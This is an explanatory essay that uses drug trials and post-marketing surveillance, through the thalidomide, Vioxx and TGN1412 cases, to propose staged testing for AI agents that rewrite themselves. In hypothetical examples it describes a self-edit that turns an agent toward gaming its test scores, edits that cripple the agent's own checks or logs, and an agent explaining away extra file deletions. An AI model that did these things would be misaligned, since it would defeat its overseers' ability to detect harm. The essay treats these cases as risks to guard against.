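# Drug trials and post-marketing surveillance as a model for an agent that modifies itself

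## How are new drugs tested, and what would it mean for an agent to test a change to itself?

Developers test a new drug in stages, first in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then on thousands. Doctors continue to report harms after it goes on sale. The first human trials are small to limit how many people a harmful drug could injure, and later trials are larger because small, short studies miss some harms.

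Some AI agents now raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. In 2026 several research systems let an agent rewrite parts of itself, including its instructions and its code. A rewrite can make the agent better at its work, but it can also do damage that takes a while to show. Whether the method used to test drugs suits such an agent depends on the details of both, and medicine has a much longer record.

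### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and its public guide describes the usual steps for testing them. Before anyone takes a drug, researchers must do preclinical research to find out whether it could cause serious harm, according to the FDA's *Step 2*. Biotility, a University of Florida programme, divides this research into in vitro work, on cells and tissues in the laboratory, and in vivo work, in living animals. Most drugs tested in animals are never tested in people, according to the FDA's account of the review process.

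The sponsor, the organisation developing the drug, then applies to the FDA for permission to test it on people. The application contains the animal results, manufacturing details, study plans and any earlier human data. The FDA has 30 days to respond and can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study, for example if volunteers would face unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, according to FDA's *Step 3*, the part of the guide that covers research in people.

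In phase I, researchers start with a dose based on animal data and raise it to find how much the body can tolerate, recording side effects as they go. Most volunteers are healthy, but cancer drugs are tested in patients who have that cancer. Phase II tests the drug in a few hundred people who have the disease. These studies can give the first signs of benefit, but the FDA considers them too small to show whether a drug works, and researchers use them largely to design phase III. Phase III trials are large comparisons that also supply most of the safety data, since bigger and longer studies are more likely to catch rare or slow harms. A developer needs adequate data from two large, controlled trials before it can apply to sell the drug.

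Phase IV studies take place after approval. Alongside them, the FDA runs MedWatch, a voluntary scheme through which doctors and consumers report suspected harms. Important new risks usually end up on the drug's label. Post-marketing surveillance means collecting evidence of harm once a drug is on sale. Thalidomide and Vioxx, which injured many people before their makers withdrew them, are the standard examples of why it matters.

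Few candidate drugs get that far. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a white paper for the data company Citeline, counted 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, each for one drug and one disease. The table lists his pass rates beside the FDA's rounder figures.

| Stage | Main question | Participants | Length | Share moving on, FDA | Share moving on, Chancellor |
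|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | What dose can the body tolerate, and with what immediate side effects? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Are there signs of benefit, and which side effects appear in patients? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Does the drug benefit a specific group of patients? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% | 55.0% |
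| Regulator's review | Do the data justify sale? | None | | | 91.8% |
| Phase IV | What appears in wider use? | Several thousand | | | |

Multiplying Chancellor's four rates gives 6.7%, so about one in fifteen programmes that enter phase I ends in approval. The FDA's percentages are undated, and it is unclear whether they are shares of the drugs that entered each phase or of all the drugs that started phase I. Neither reading matches Chancellor's 55% pass rate for phase III (the second implies 76% or more). His count is the better guide because its dates are known.

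The measured success rate of drug development depends on what is counted. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,092 active ingredients at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022 and counted each ingredient once, at its first approval. The average success rate was 14.3%, ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. That average gives every company equal weight; pooling all the ingredients gives 274 approvals out of 2,092, or 13.1%. AbbVie's low rate may be partly due to the method, which leaves out approvals for further uses of an existing drug. AbbVie put much of its effort into extending the uses of its best-seller, Humira, which now has a dozen.

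A low pass rate does not mean that most candidates are dangerous. Companies also drop drugs for lack of a market, and Chancellor explains the steep fall in phase I success (from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23) partly by companies now looking for signs of benefit in phase I and abandoning weak drugs sooner. Still, in *Need for NAMs*, a synthesis of published studies going back to 1963, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) attribute about 77% of reported failures to biology, meaning safety, efficacy or the way the body handles the drug. They put overall failure between 80% and 91% in every decade since the 1960s. Several of them belong to groups that campaign against animal experiments, and they read the record as evidence that animal tests predict human results badly, an inference they defended against a critic in *Six decades of evidence*. The failure rate itself is better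 supported, because it agrees with what the industry's own analysts report.

Roughly nine in ten of the drug candidates that developers put forward were never approved, even though they had already done well in the laboratory and in animals. We can't infer from this how many of an agent's proposed changes would be bad, but it is a good reason to distrust a proposer's confidence in a change that has passed only early, limited tests.

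### What makes a trial a fair comparison

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients on a new drug develop headaches. That doesn't show that the drug caused them, because many people get headaches anyway. Researchers also need the background rate, which is how often the harm occurs without the drug. They get it from a control group of similar patients who, according to the FDA, usually receive a placebo (a dummy treatment) or a different drug. If 97 of 1,000 control patients also have headaches, the drug probably isn't the cause.

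The two groups have to be alike for this to work. If doctors chose who received the drug, they might favour the sickest patients or the healthiest, and the results would reflect those choices as well as the drug's effect. Randomisation assigns patients by chance, so any remaining differences between the groups, including ones nobody thought to record, are accidental. Statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

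Blinding reduces bias from expectations. Patients who know they are taking a promising new drug may report feeling better, and a doctor who knows they are taking it may interpret an ambiguous scan more favorably. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who is in which group until the end.

The researchers must also choose their endpoints in advance. An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures to decide whether a treatment works or harms, such as death within a year. When the outcome that matters takes too long to observe, a trial may use a surrogate endpoint that is easier to measure, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Choosing one primary endpoint in advance stops researchers from measuring twenty outcomes and reporting whichever came out well. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Two Decades of Rising Protocol Complexity*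 (2026), the median trial on the US public register still names a single primary endpoint, although the median total number of endpoints rose from three to seven between 2004 and 2025.

Drug testing is divided among several groups. The sponsor, usually a company, develops the drug and stands to gain from its sale. Investigators are the doctors and researchers who treat the participants and record what happens. Many large trials also have a monitoring board, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians who can look at the results while everyone else remains blind to them, and who can recommend stopping early if one group is faring much worse. The regulator makes the final decision, with review teams that examine all the data and approve or refuse the drug, according to FDA's *The Drug Development Process*.

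The FDA decides whether to approve a drug, which keeps the decision away from the manufacturer that profits from approval, at least in outline. The manufacturer still shapes the evidence, because it may write the study plan. The FDA gives developers wide latitude in design and does not require them to follow its advice.

### Agents that change themselves

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to whatever determines its own behaviour, including its instructions, memory, tools, code, goals and weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Real systems cannot produce such proofs, so current designs test their changes instead, as drug developers test new drugs.

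*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the clearest examples of testing an agent's changes to itself. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that can rewrite both parts. The experiment starts with one simple hyperagent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few working descendants. The parent receives the locations of its own code and earlier test results, and it produces a changed copy. The system runs the copy on a set of tasks, records its score and adds it to the archive.

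Over many rounds, the hyperagents improved at tasks such as reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They also built tools to help them improve further, including a lasting memory and a record of their own performance. The rewriting methods they evolved on paper review and robotics later produced better agents for grading olympiad mathematics. These are benchmark results, and Zhang and colleagues state that they do not establish open-ended or accelerating improvement.

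This is self-modification in the strict sense, because the program edits a copy of itself. The underlying language model stayed frozen, though, and people fixed the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The parent stays in the archive, so a researcher can compare the current version (the agent as it stands) with the modified version (the same agent with the proposed change).

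Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, ranks the changes an agent might make by how risky he judges them. He rates revising the current answer as the lowest risk, followed by changes to memory, to skills, and to prompts and planning. He rates changes to weights as high risk, and changes to the machinery that produces future improvements as the highest. The order is plausible, but it is a judgement in a design proposal, with no experiment to support it. Revising an answer is not self-modification under the definition above, since the agent behaves the same way on the next task.

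AI laboratories also use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next model. People often call this self-improvement, but the term fits only loosely, because the model that does the work keeps its own weights. The change appears in a successor that engineers train separately and people can examine before release. Training a model on data it generated itself is an intermediate case. It is self-modification in the strict sense if the model starts the update and applies it to itself, but not if engineers collect the data and decide to train on it. The difference matters for testing because, when engineers train a successor, someone other than the changed system can judge the result.

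### Why test a change before adopting it?

The most obvious danger is that a change will damage the agent's skills. An agent that fails once at a task might write a broad rule into its memory and then follow it in many situations where it does harm. Yang warns against this and recommends lowering the agent's confidence in any such rule when evidence conflicts with it.

Damage to goals is harder to see, because the agent may stay just as capable. Suppose an agent edits its instructions, changing its aim from writing code that works to getting a high score on its tests. Its scores might even go up. Yang cites research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong objective outside its training conditions. A change of this kind could easily pass a test of skill.

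A change can also impair the agent's ability to notice damage, which is the strongest reason to test it beforehand. If the edit touches the code that checks results, or the memory of past failures, the modified version may find nothing wrong with itself. A rough medical equivalent would be a drug that clouded the judgement of the doctors running its trial. An agent can keep a checkpoint, a saved copy that it can restore, but this helps only if something still works well enough to trigger the restore. In the main experiments in *Hyperagents*, the agents could not alter the scoring, and Yang likewise puts the evaluator where the agent cannot alter it.

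Yang also gives an acceptance rule, a rule for deciding from test results whether the modified version replaces the current one. Among other conditions, the modified version must beat the current one by a set margin on held-out tasks (tasks withheld from the agent while it prepared the change) and reach a minimum safety score.

Testing a self-modification can be compared to a drug trial, although no published work appears to set out the comparison in full, and the matching below is an inference from two separate literatures. The proposed change corresponds to the drug and the agent to the patient. Runs of the modified version form the treated group, and runs of the current version form the control group. The acceptance rule corresponds to approval, and monitoring the agent after adoption corresponds to phase IV.

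Some parts of drug testing work better for an agent than they do in medicine. A researcher can give both versions of the agent the same task from the same starting point, whereas a doctor cannot give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time. The division of labour is much harder to reproduce. An agent left to itself would be sponsor, investigator, patient and regulator at once, so some writers on AI policy want an outside body to approve AI systems much as the FDA approves drugs. Which features of drug testing still work when the thing being tested is a change to the agent, which fail, and why?

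## Why did thalidomide and Vioxx harm so many people before they were withdrawn?

Doctors prescribed thalidomide for four years and Vioxx for more than five before the manufacturers withdrew them. Small trials were only part of the reason the drugs harmed so many people. Thalidomide injured children in the womb, but nobody had tested it on pregnant women. Vioxx caused heart attacks, and one of the manufacturer's trials had shown an increase in them four and a half years before sales stopped.

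### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal first made thalidomide in 1954. The drug made animals drowsy, and even high doses rarely killed them. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the company extrapolated these results to humans in 1956 and printed leaflets that recommended the drug for complaints ranging from anxiety to tuberculosis. The leaflets also encouraged pregnant women to take it.

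Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and sales spread to 46 countries. It relieved nausea as well as sleeplessness, so many doctors prescribed it for morning sickness. Advertisements described it as completely safe, and doctors received free packets to give to patients, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a history of the drug and its effects.

The advertisements had some basis, since a thalidomide overdose was far less likely to kill than an overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time. But the greatest danger was to the embryo. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article about a heart specialist who investigated the disaster, reports that thalidomide can block the growth of arms and legs if a woman takes it between about the 35th and 49th day of pregnancy. Many of the children had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow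 close to the trunk because the long bones are missing or very short. Others had damaged ears, eyes or internal organs. Nobody knows how many children the drug injured, but *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* gives the usual estimate as more than 10,000. Thousands of other pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

Before licensing, nobody screened thalidomide in humans, according to *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy*, and the animal tests made it look safe. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because neither a thousand extra rats that weren't pregnant nor a large trial in men could have revealed birth defects. Tests in pregnant rats might also have missed them, because species can react differently to the same drug. *Thalidomide-Revisited* credits the disaster with establishing this, which changed how companies tested medicines.

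On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed an early warning about a different harm, in a letter from Leslie Florence, a Scottish family doctor. The letter described patients who had taken thalidomide for between eight months and two years. They had tingling in their feet and then their hands, and some had cramps or became unsteady, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

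Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing an application to sell thalidomide in the United States, noticed the letter. She asked the American company for better evidence of safety and would not approve the drug without it. The law then allowed a company to start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, so Kelsey had to keep objecting. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the country in those years, but the company had already given samples to doctors, and some affected children were born.

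Kelsey first held up the drug's application because the company had not shown that it was safe. Her refusal protected people from birth defects that nobody had yet linked to thalidomide.

In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, connected phocomelia with thalidomide. Grünenthal withdrew the drug by the end of the month. In December William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, reported the same suspicion in *The Lancet*. His midwife colleague Pat Sparrow had noticed the pattern.

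The US Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. The requirement to prove a benefit would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The approval requirement was more relevant, because a drug could no longer be approved by default if one reviewer did not object within 60 days.

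An agent that tests its own changes would repeat the thalidomide mistake if its tests left out the situation in which a change does harm. Suppose it shortens its memory to work faster, then tries the change on tasks that take ten minutes. The modified version does well, and would do just as well on ten thousand more such tasks. But in a job that lasts several days, it forgets what its user forbade at the start. The harm could also fall on someone else, for example if the agent starts writing notes that it understands but that mislead another agent who inherits them.

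Before it runs more tests, an agent needs to ask which tasks and which people its tests leave out. It won't think of everything, so it's good to follow Kelsey's default and keep the current version until there is adequate evidence for the new one, even if nobody can name what might go wrong.

### Why a rare defect is easier to notice than extra heart attacks

Two doctors working separately could identify thalidomide's effect without a trial because phocomelia is otherwise very rare. Suppose that, without any drug, it affects one birth in 100,000. An obstetrician who delivers 200 babies a year would expect to see one case every 500 years. Three cases in a few months would almost certainly not be a coincidence.

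An increase in heart attacks is harder to notice because heart attacks are already common. In studies of painkillers like Vioxx, between 7.9 and 12.4 of every 1,000 people in the comparison groups had a heart attack each year. At the higher rate, a doctor with 50 such patients would expect about one heart attack every 19 months. If a drug doubled the risk, the doctor would see one about every ten months. No doctor could reliably notice that change, and each patient would probably be old enough or ill enough that a heart attack would not seem surprising. Only a large controlled comparison would reliably show the increase.

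Phocomelia was normally rare, so the rise in cases showed that something had changed, but the link to thalidomide was not obvious at once. The first isolated case dates from 1956, and doctors reported about 3,000 over the next five years, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The cases were spread over many hospitals and countries, and the children were born months after their mothers had taken the tablets. Doctors considered inherited disease, pollution and nuclear tests before Lenz linked the cases to thalidomide.

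The same distinction applies to an agent. If a change made it sign every email with a stranger's name, the first person to receive one would notice. If the change raised the share of its programs with a security flaw from 4% to 8%, nobody could tell by reading them one at a time, because the agent wrote flawed programs before the change too. To detect the increase, the agent would also need its unmodified version as a control.

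### Vioxx

The American company Merck developed Vioxx, whose generic name is rofecoxib, for people with arthritis and other pain. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two forms of an enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx mainly blocks COX-2, so Merck expected it to relieve pain as well as the older drugs with less damage to the stomach.

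Merck gave its own history of Vioxx in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a briefing for the FDA's outside advisers. Several months before the main arthritis trials ended, studies of volunteers showed that the drug lowered the body's production of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clotting. In theory, this could cause more clots, and so more heart attacks and strokes. Merck sent the data to the FDA with its application in 1998. It appointed panels of outside specialists to review suspected clots in later trials without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

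The application for Vioxx covered about 5,400 patients in eight trials. Patients on Vioxx had slightly fewer clotting events than those on older painkillers, with a relative risk (the rate on Vioxx divided by the rate on the older drugs) of 0.92. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the trials were too small to rule out a risk two-thirds higher. The FDA approved Vioxx on 21 May 1999 without knowing whether it caused heart attacks.

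Merck had already started a bigger trial, VIGOR, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Half of its 8,076 patients, all with rheumatoid arthritis, took naproxen. The rest took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Patients typically stayed in the trial for nine months, and Merck received the first results in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many ulcers, bleeds and perforations as those on naproxen. But 45 of the 4,047 patients on Vioxx had a confirmed clotting event, compared with 19 of the 4,029 on naproxen. Heart attacks accounted for most of the difference.

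VIGOR had no placebo group, as *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out, so its result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation and had some evidence for it. Naproxen taken twice a day suppressed clotting about as strongly as aspirin, and none of the other painkillers Merck compared sustained this between doses. In a trial of 464 heart patients, a related drug, flurbiprofen, had reduced heart attacks by 71%. But no trial had tested whether naproxen itself prevented them.

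Naproxen could explain the whole difference between the groups only if it had reduced clotting events by 58%, and heart attacks alone by about 80%, since FDA files showed five times as many heart attacks in the Vioxx group as in the naproxen group. The VIGOR paper reported a fourfold difference. In December 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern that it had omitted three heart attacks.

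Whichever explanation was right, a patient who took Vioxx instead of naproxen had a higher risk of a heart attack. Even if naproxen protected the heart, that could excuse Vioxx only for patients who would otherwise have taken something else or nothing. Vioxx also prevented about as many serious stomach events in VIGOR as it added clots. A doctor could reasonably have prescribed it to someone with a history of ulcers and a healthy heart, but both doctor and patient needed to know about the risk.

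### Four years of further evidence

Merck checked two ongoing placebo-controlled trials in people with early Alzheimer's disease, which showed no overall excess of clotting events. It also repeatedly pooled its trial results and found a difference only when Vioxx was compared with naproxen.

The Alzheimer's trials still showed signs of trouble. Thirty-six patients died while taking Vioxx, against 19 on placebo, though Merck found no particular cause of death to explain the gap. The risk of clots also seemed lower with Vioxx for the first 18 months and higher after that. Merck checked this against its pooled data, found no such pattern and put it down to chance.

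Merck never ran a large trial in people with arthritis to determine whether Vioxx harmed the heart. Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication, reported a company executive as saying that it would be hard to recruit patients with pain for a long placebo trial. Merck planned instead to combine the heart results of three placebo trials that were testing Vioxx against colon polyps, colon cancer and prostate cancer, with over 25,000 people in all. It finished the plan in October 2002, two and a half years after VIGOR. An outside board was supposed to monitor the combined results, but it never met, because the first of the three trials led Merck to withdraw the drug.

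Meanwhile, Merck kept selling Vioxx. *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib* reports that in 2001 the FDA criticised the company for playing down a possible risk of stroke when promoting the drug. In April 2002 the agency had Merck add precautions about heart risks to the label. In *Failing the Public Health*, the cardiologist Eric Topol called this the FDA's only significant action on the drug. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that on 7 September 2004 Merck faxed Australian doctors a letter to reassure them about the drug's effect on the heart.

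The polyp trial, APPROVe, randomly assigned 2,586 people to Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. In September 2004 its monitoring board recommended stopping the trial because the Vioxx group was having more heart attacks and strokes than the placebo group (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). Merck learned of this on 23 September and withdrew Vioxx worldwide a week later. By then more than 80 million patients had taken it. The table gives the main results in order.

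| Date | Trial or trials | Vioxx compared with | Relative risk of a clotting event | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Eight arthritis trials | Ibuprofen, diclofenac or nabumetone | 0.92 | 0.50 to 1.67 |
| March 2000 | VIGOR | Naproxen | 2.38 | 1.39 to 4.00 |
| September 2000 | Alzheimer's trials, interim | Placebo | 0.85 | 0.53 to 1.35 |
| June 2003 | Alzheimer's trials, final | Placebo | 1.01 | 0.67 to 1.53 |
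| September 2004 | APPROVe | Placebo | 1.92 | Entirely above 1 (p = 0.008) |

APPROVe was less than a third of the size of VIGOR, but it answered the question VIGOR had left open. It ran for longer, and it had a placebo group, so nobody could attribute the difference to the comparison drug.

### When was there enough evidence to act?

Five weeks after the withdrawal, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, argued that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier. To find when a careful reader of all the trials would first have seen the danger, they used a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials one at a time in the order their data became available and recalculates the combined result after each.

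Before the VIGOR trial, the combined trials of Vioxx included 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks, with no sign of a difference in risk between patients on the drug and those in the comparison groups. VIGOR added 24 heart attacks. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 among 20,742 patients, and those on Vioxx had 2.30 times the heart attack risk of the comparison groups. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in a hundred times.

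Jüni and colleagues tested the naproxen theory too. In 11 observational studies, which follow patients in ordinary care without assigning their treatment, naproxen users had about 14% fewer heart attacks, an effect far too small to explain the VIGOR result. Studies Merck funded tended to find a larger protective effect than the others.

"Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib: cumulative meta-analysis" compared trials of Vioxx (rofecoxib) according to who had judged the heart attacks. The relative risk of a heart attack on Vioxx was 3.88 in trials where an outside committee had reviewed the cases and 0.79 in the others. The trials with outside committees differed in other ways, and the largest of them was VIGOR, so the contrast doesn't prove that unsupervised investigators misjudged cases, but it is a good reason to have outsiders judge them.

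Merck replied that the analysis was neither comprehensive nor new and left out two important studies, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. The company said it had been vigilant in monitoring and disclosing the drug's effects on the heart. Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, had accused Merck and the FDA of acting out of self-interest, and a senior FDA official called his allegations "flat-out wrong".

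Merck's objection has some merit. Jüni and colleagues included only trials in arthritis and back pain, which excluded the reassuring Alzheimer's results. Most of the excess risk in their analysis came from comparisons with naproxen. Against placebo the relative risk was 1.04, but there were so few heart attacks that the true rate could have been anywhere from a third of the placebo rate to three times it. *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* (2005), a comment in a Norwegian medical journal, reports that the Swedish drug regulator reviewed the same data and concluded that no controlled trial before APPROVe had shown Vioxx to be different from placebo.

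Joseph Ross and colleagues later tried to answer this using placebo comparisons alone, pooling 30 of Merck's trials with 20,152 participants, HCPLive reported. By December 2000 the rate of death or clotting events was 2.18 times as high with Vioxx as with placebo, according to HealthDay. Six months later, with more data, it was 1.35 times as high, and by September 2004 it was 1.43 times as high. In a letter to The Irish Times, Merck objected that the analysis used unreliable methods and no new data, and that paid consultants to lawyers suing the company had written it. The researchers' financial interest and the drop from 2.18 are reasons for caution, but the excess persisted as the data grew, and APPROVe, a randomised trial that Merck sponsored, confirmed it.

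The evidence in 2000 showed that Vioxx was worse for the heart than a drug many patients could have taken instead, and there was already a biological explanation for why it might cause clots. This did not prove that Vioxx was worse than a placebo, but it was enough to justify a prominent warning and a trial designed to answer that question. Whether it also justified a complete withdrawal is less clear, because some patients had good reason to avoid the older drugs.

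Limited access to data was part of the problem. Independent investigators could not see all the clinical trial results, according to ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall*, and Jüni and colleagues needed FDA files for their analysis. Merck and the FDA could see far more, but neither published a running total of results from all the trials.

The delay in withdrawing Vioxx probably harmed many people. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reports that David Graham of the FDA's Office of Drug Safety and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They combined the number of prescriptions with the background rate of heart attacks and the relative risks from two of Merck's trials, which were 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses. The range is wide almost entirely because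 the background rate was 7.9 per 1,000 people a year in one study and 12.4 in another.

The relative risks are also uncertain. In the team's study of 1.4 million painkiller users in California, patients on standard doses of Vioxx had only about 1.5 times the risk of patients on a similar drug, celecoxib, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. If that lower figure is right, the toll was smaller, but still in the tens of thousands.

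The same relative risk also does more harm when the background rate is higher. Most of the trials admitted few people with heart disease, but in one group of American patients in ordinary care, over 40% of Vioxx users had a history of it. Jüni and colleagues calculated that Vioxx would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like those in the trials, and one for every 70 people like the patients in ordinary care.

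### The same mistake in an agent's own tests

An agent would repeat the Vioxx failure if it explained away evidence of harm in its own test results. Suppose an agent rewrites its instructions to finish programming jobs sooner, and measures the time saved. According to the logs, the modified version also wrongly deleted files twice as often as the current one. Because the agent has put work into the change and can see that it saves time, it might decide that the current version had been unusually careful on those tasks, much as Merck decided that naproxen had been protecting the patients who took it.

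An agent has less excuse for leaving such a question open. Merck would have had to recruit thousands of people in pain and give half of them a placebo, but an agent can run both versions again on new tasks in an afternoon. It can also add an older checkpoint as a third group to find out whether the current version was unusually careful or the modified version is unusually careless. Either way, if the modified version deletes more files, that counts against it, because the agent is choosing between those two versions.

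Before it sees the results, the agent should list the harms it will count and how many of each will block the change. Yang's proposed acceptance rule includes a minimum safety score, for example, which would help here only if the score counted deleted files. The agent should also add every new test to a running total, because a difference that looks like noise in one batch may be clear across ten. Whoever judges whether a deletion was a mistake should not know which version made it. Merck's blinded panels did this well and confirmed the extra clots in VIGOR, but they had no power to act on the finding.

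## What would the phases look like for an agent that changes itself?

An agent can test a change to itself in the same order that a company tests a drug. It tries the change on an isolated copy of itself, then on a few low-stakes tasks, then on enough tasks to look for a benefit, then in a large comparison with the current version. If the change passes, the agent adopts it and keeps monitoring its effects. These five stages are adapted from the drug phases and are not an established procedure, and the task numbers in the table are illustrative.

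| Stage | Drug counterpart | Tasks | What it can reveal | What should stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy | Laboratory and animal tests | A few dummy tasks | The modified version doesn't start, or has lost a basic skill | Either of these, or an edit to code outside the proposal |
| Low-stakes tasks | Phase I | 50 | Common, obvious harm | Any serious harm, or a failure that the current version doesn't share |
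| Test of benefit | Phase II | 500 | Signs of improvement, less common harm | No improvement on the chosen endpoint, or new harm |
| Large comparison | Phase III | 5,000 | Size of the benefit, and kinds of task that got worse | The benefit vanishes on fresh tasks, or harm exceeds the current version's |
| Adoption under watch | Phase IV | Real work | Harm in long jobs or untested situations | Harm above the background rate |

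Suppose a coding agent can edit a file only by rewriting the whole file, and it proposes a tool that replaces a single passage. On the isolated copy, someone checks that the modified version starts, can still edit files, and differs from the current version only in its editing tool. If the change also altered the code that logs the agent's actions, the trial should end there, because every later stage relies on the log.

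Suppose the tool changes the wrong passage when the same line occurs twice in a file. The low-stakes tasks, such as correcting spelling in throwaway projects, would soon reveal this fault if such files are common. But they can't show whether the tool makes the agent better, because one or two extra successes in 50 could easily be luck. So in a stage this small, a change should be rejected only if it does harm.

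The agent can look for a benefit at 500 tasks, using an endpoint it chose beforehand, such as the share of bugs it fixes. If it finds none, it should drop the change without running the large comparison, just as companies drop most drugs after phase II. If it finds one, it should run that comparison on fresh tasks and look at each type of task separately, since a tool that helps with short files might damage long ones. After adoption, the agent can give the modified version a tenth of its real work and leave the rest to the current version. The current version then serves as a control group while the new tool is used on files that nobody thought to include in the tests.

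The agent has some advantages over a drug company before it runs any comparisons. It can first test a change on a copy of itself, whereas a company has to start with a different species. It can also reset the copy after each task, so a failure does the copy no lasting harm. But a reset doesn't undo effects outside the agent, such as an email the copy sent to a customer. Resetting after every task also hides harms that build up, such as a memory that slowly fills with wrong notes, so some test runs should go on for many tasks without a reset.

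### How much harm the stages prevent

Suppose a trial has stages of 50, 500 and 5,000 tasks, and it ends after any stage in which the agent fails a task. If a change makes the agent fail on 2% of tasks that the current version always gets right, the changed agent has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of passing the first stage.

| Stage | Tasks | Chance that the trial gets this far | Failures if it does | Expected failures |
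|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes tasks | 50 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Test of benefit | 500 | 36.4% | 10 | 3.64 |
| Large comparison | 5,000 | 0.0015% | 100 | 0.0015 |
| Total | 5,550 | | 111 | 4.64 |

Staging reduces the expected number of failures to about 4.6, compared with 111 if the agent ran all 5,550 tasks at once. It also saves work, because the trial of such a change uses only about 232 tasks on average. Most of the remaining harm comes from the jump from 50 tasks to 500. An extra stage of 150 tasks between them would cut the expected failures to about 2.3 but add another pause. The stages protect less well against rarer harms, which often reach the last stage.

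The example assumes that the agent sees every failure. If its checks catch only half of them, the expected number of failures rises to about 7.4, or to about 43 if they catch one in ten. If they catch none, the agent runs all 5,550 tasks, causes 111 failures and adopts the change.

It also assumes that failures are independent, meaning one task's result gives no information about another's. In practice a fault may affect only one kind of work. If all 50 early tasks come from the same project, they may amount to little more than one test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the estimated uncertainty in a model's average score. An agent should therefore spread even its first few tasks over as many kinds of work as it can.

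Ending the trial after one failure makes sense only if the current version never fails in that way. Suppose both versions fail on 1% of tasks for reasons unrelated to the change. A harmless change would then have about a 0.4% chance of passing the first two stages. To avoid this, the agent should count only the tasks on which the modified version fails and the current one succeeds, and still allow for an occasional chance failure.

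Finally, the example counts failures without considering how serious they are. An average of 4.6 failures is acceptable if each one spoils a test file, but not if each one wipes a customer's database. Staging reduces the number of failures but not their severity.

### The danger of the first exposure

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men received TGN1412, an antibody that its developers hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease, in the drug's first trial in people. *TGN1412*, a history of the drug, reports that all six began to suffer severe reactions minutes after the first infusion, at a hospital in London. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody engineering, reports that some of them had permanent injuries.

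TGN1412 acts on T cells, a type of immune cell. A T cell normally needs two signals at once to become active, but TGN1412 could activate it without one of them, according to *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm*. The activated cells released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to start inflammation.

Tests in monkeys had not predicted this. Scientists later pointed to differences between monkeys and humans in CD28, the molecule on T cells that the drug binds to. The history of the drug points out that the monkeys had still released small amounts of cytokines, which should have made the researchers more cautious. It also criticises them for testing too little on human cells and for basing the first dose on a fraction of the amount that seemed safe in animals.

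An expert group led by Sir Gordon Duff investigated, and its recommendations changed how researchers run first trials in people. One was to treat volunteers one at a time, observing each before treating the next. The six men had all received the drug on the same morning, before anyone could know how the first would react. If the staff had treated one man and waited a day, they would probably have injured one person instead of six.

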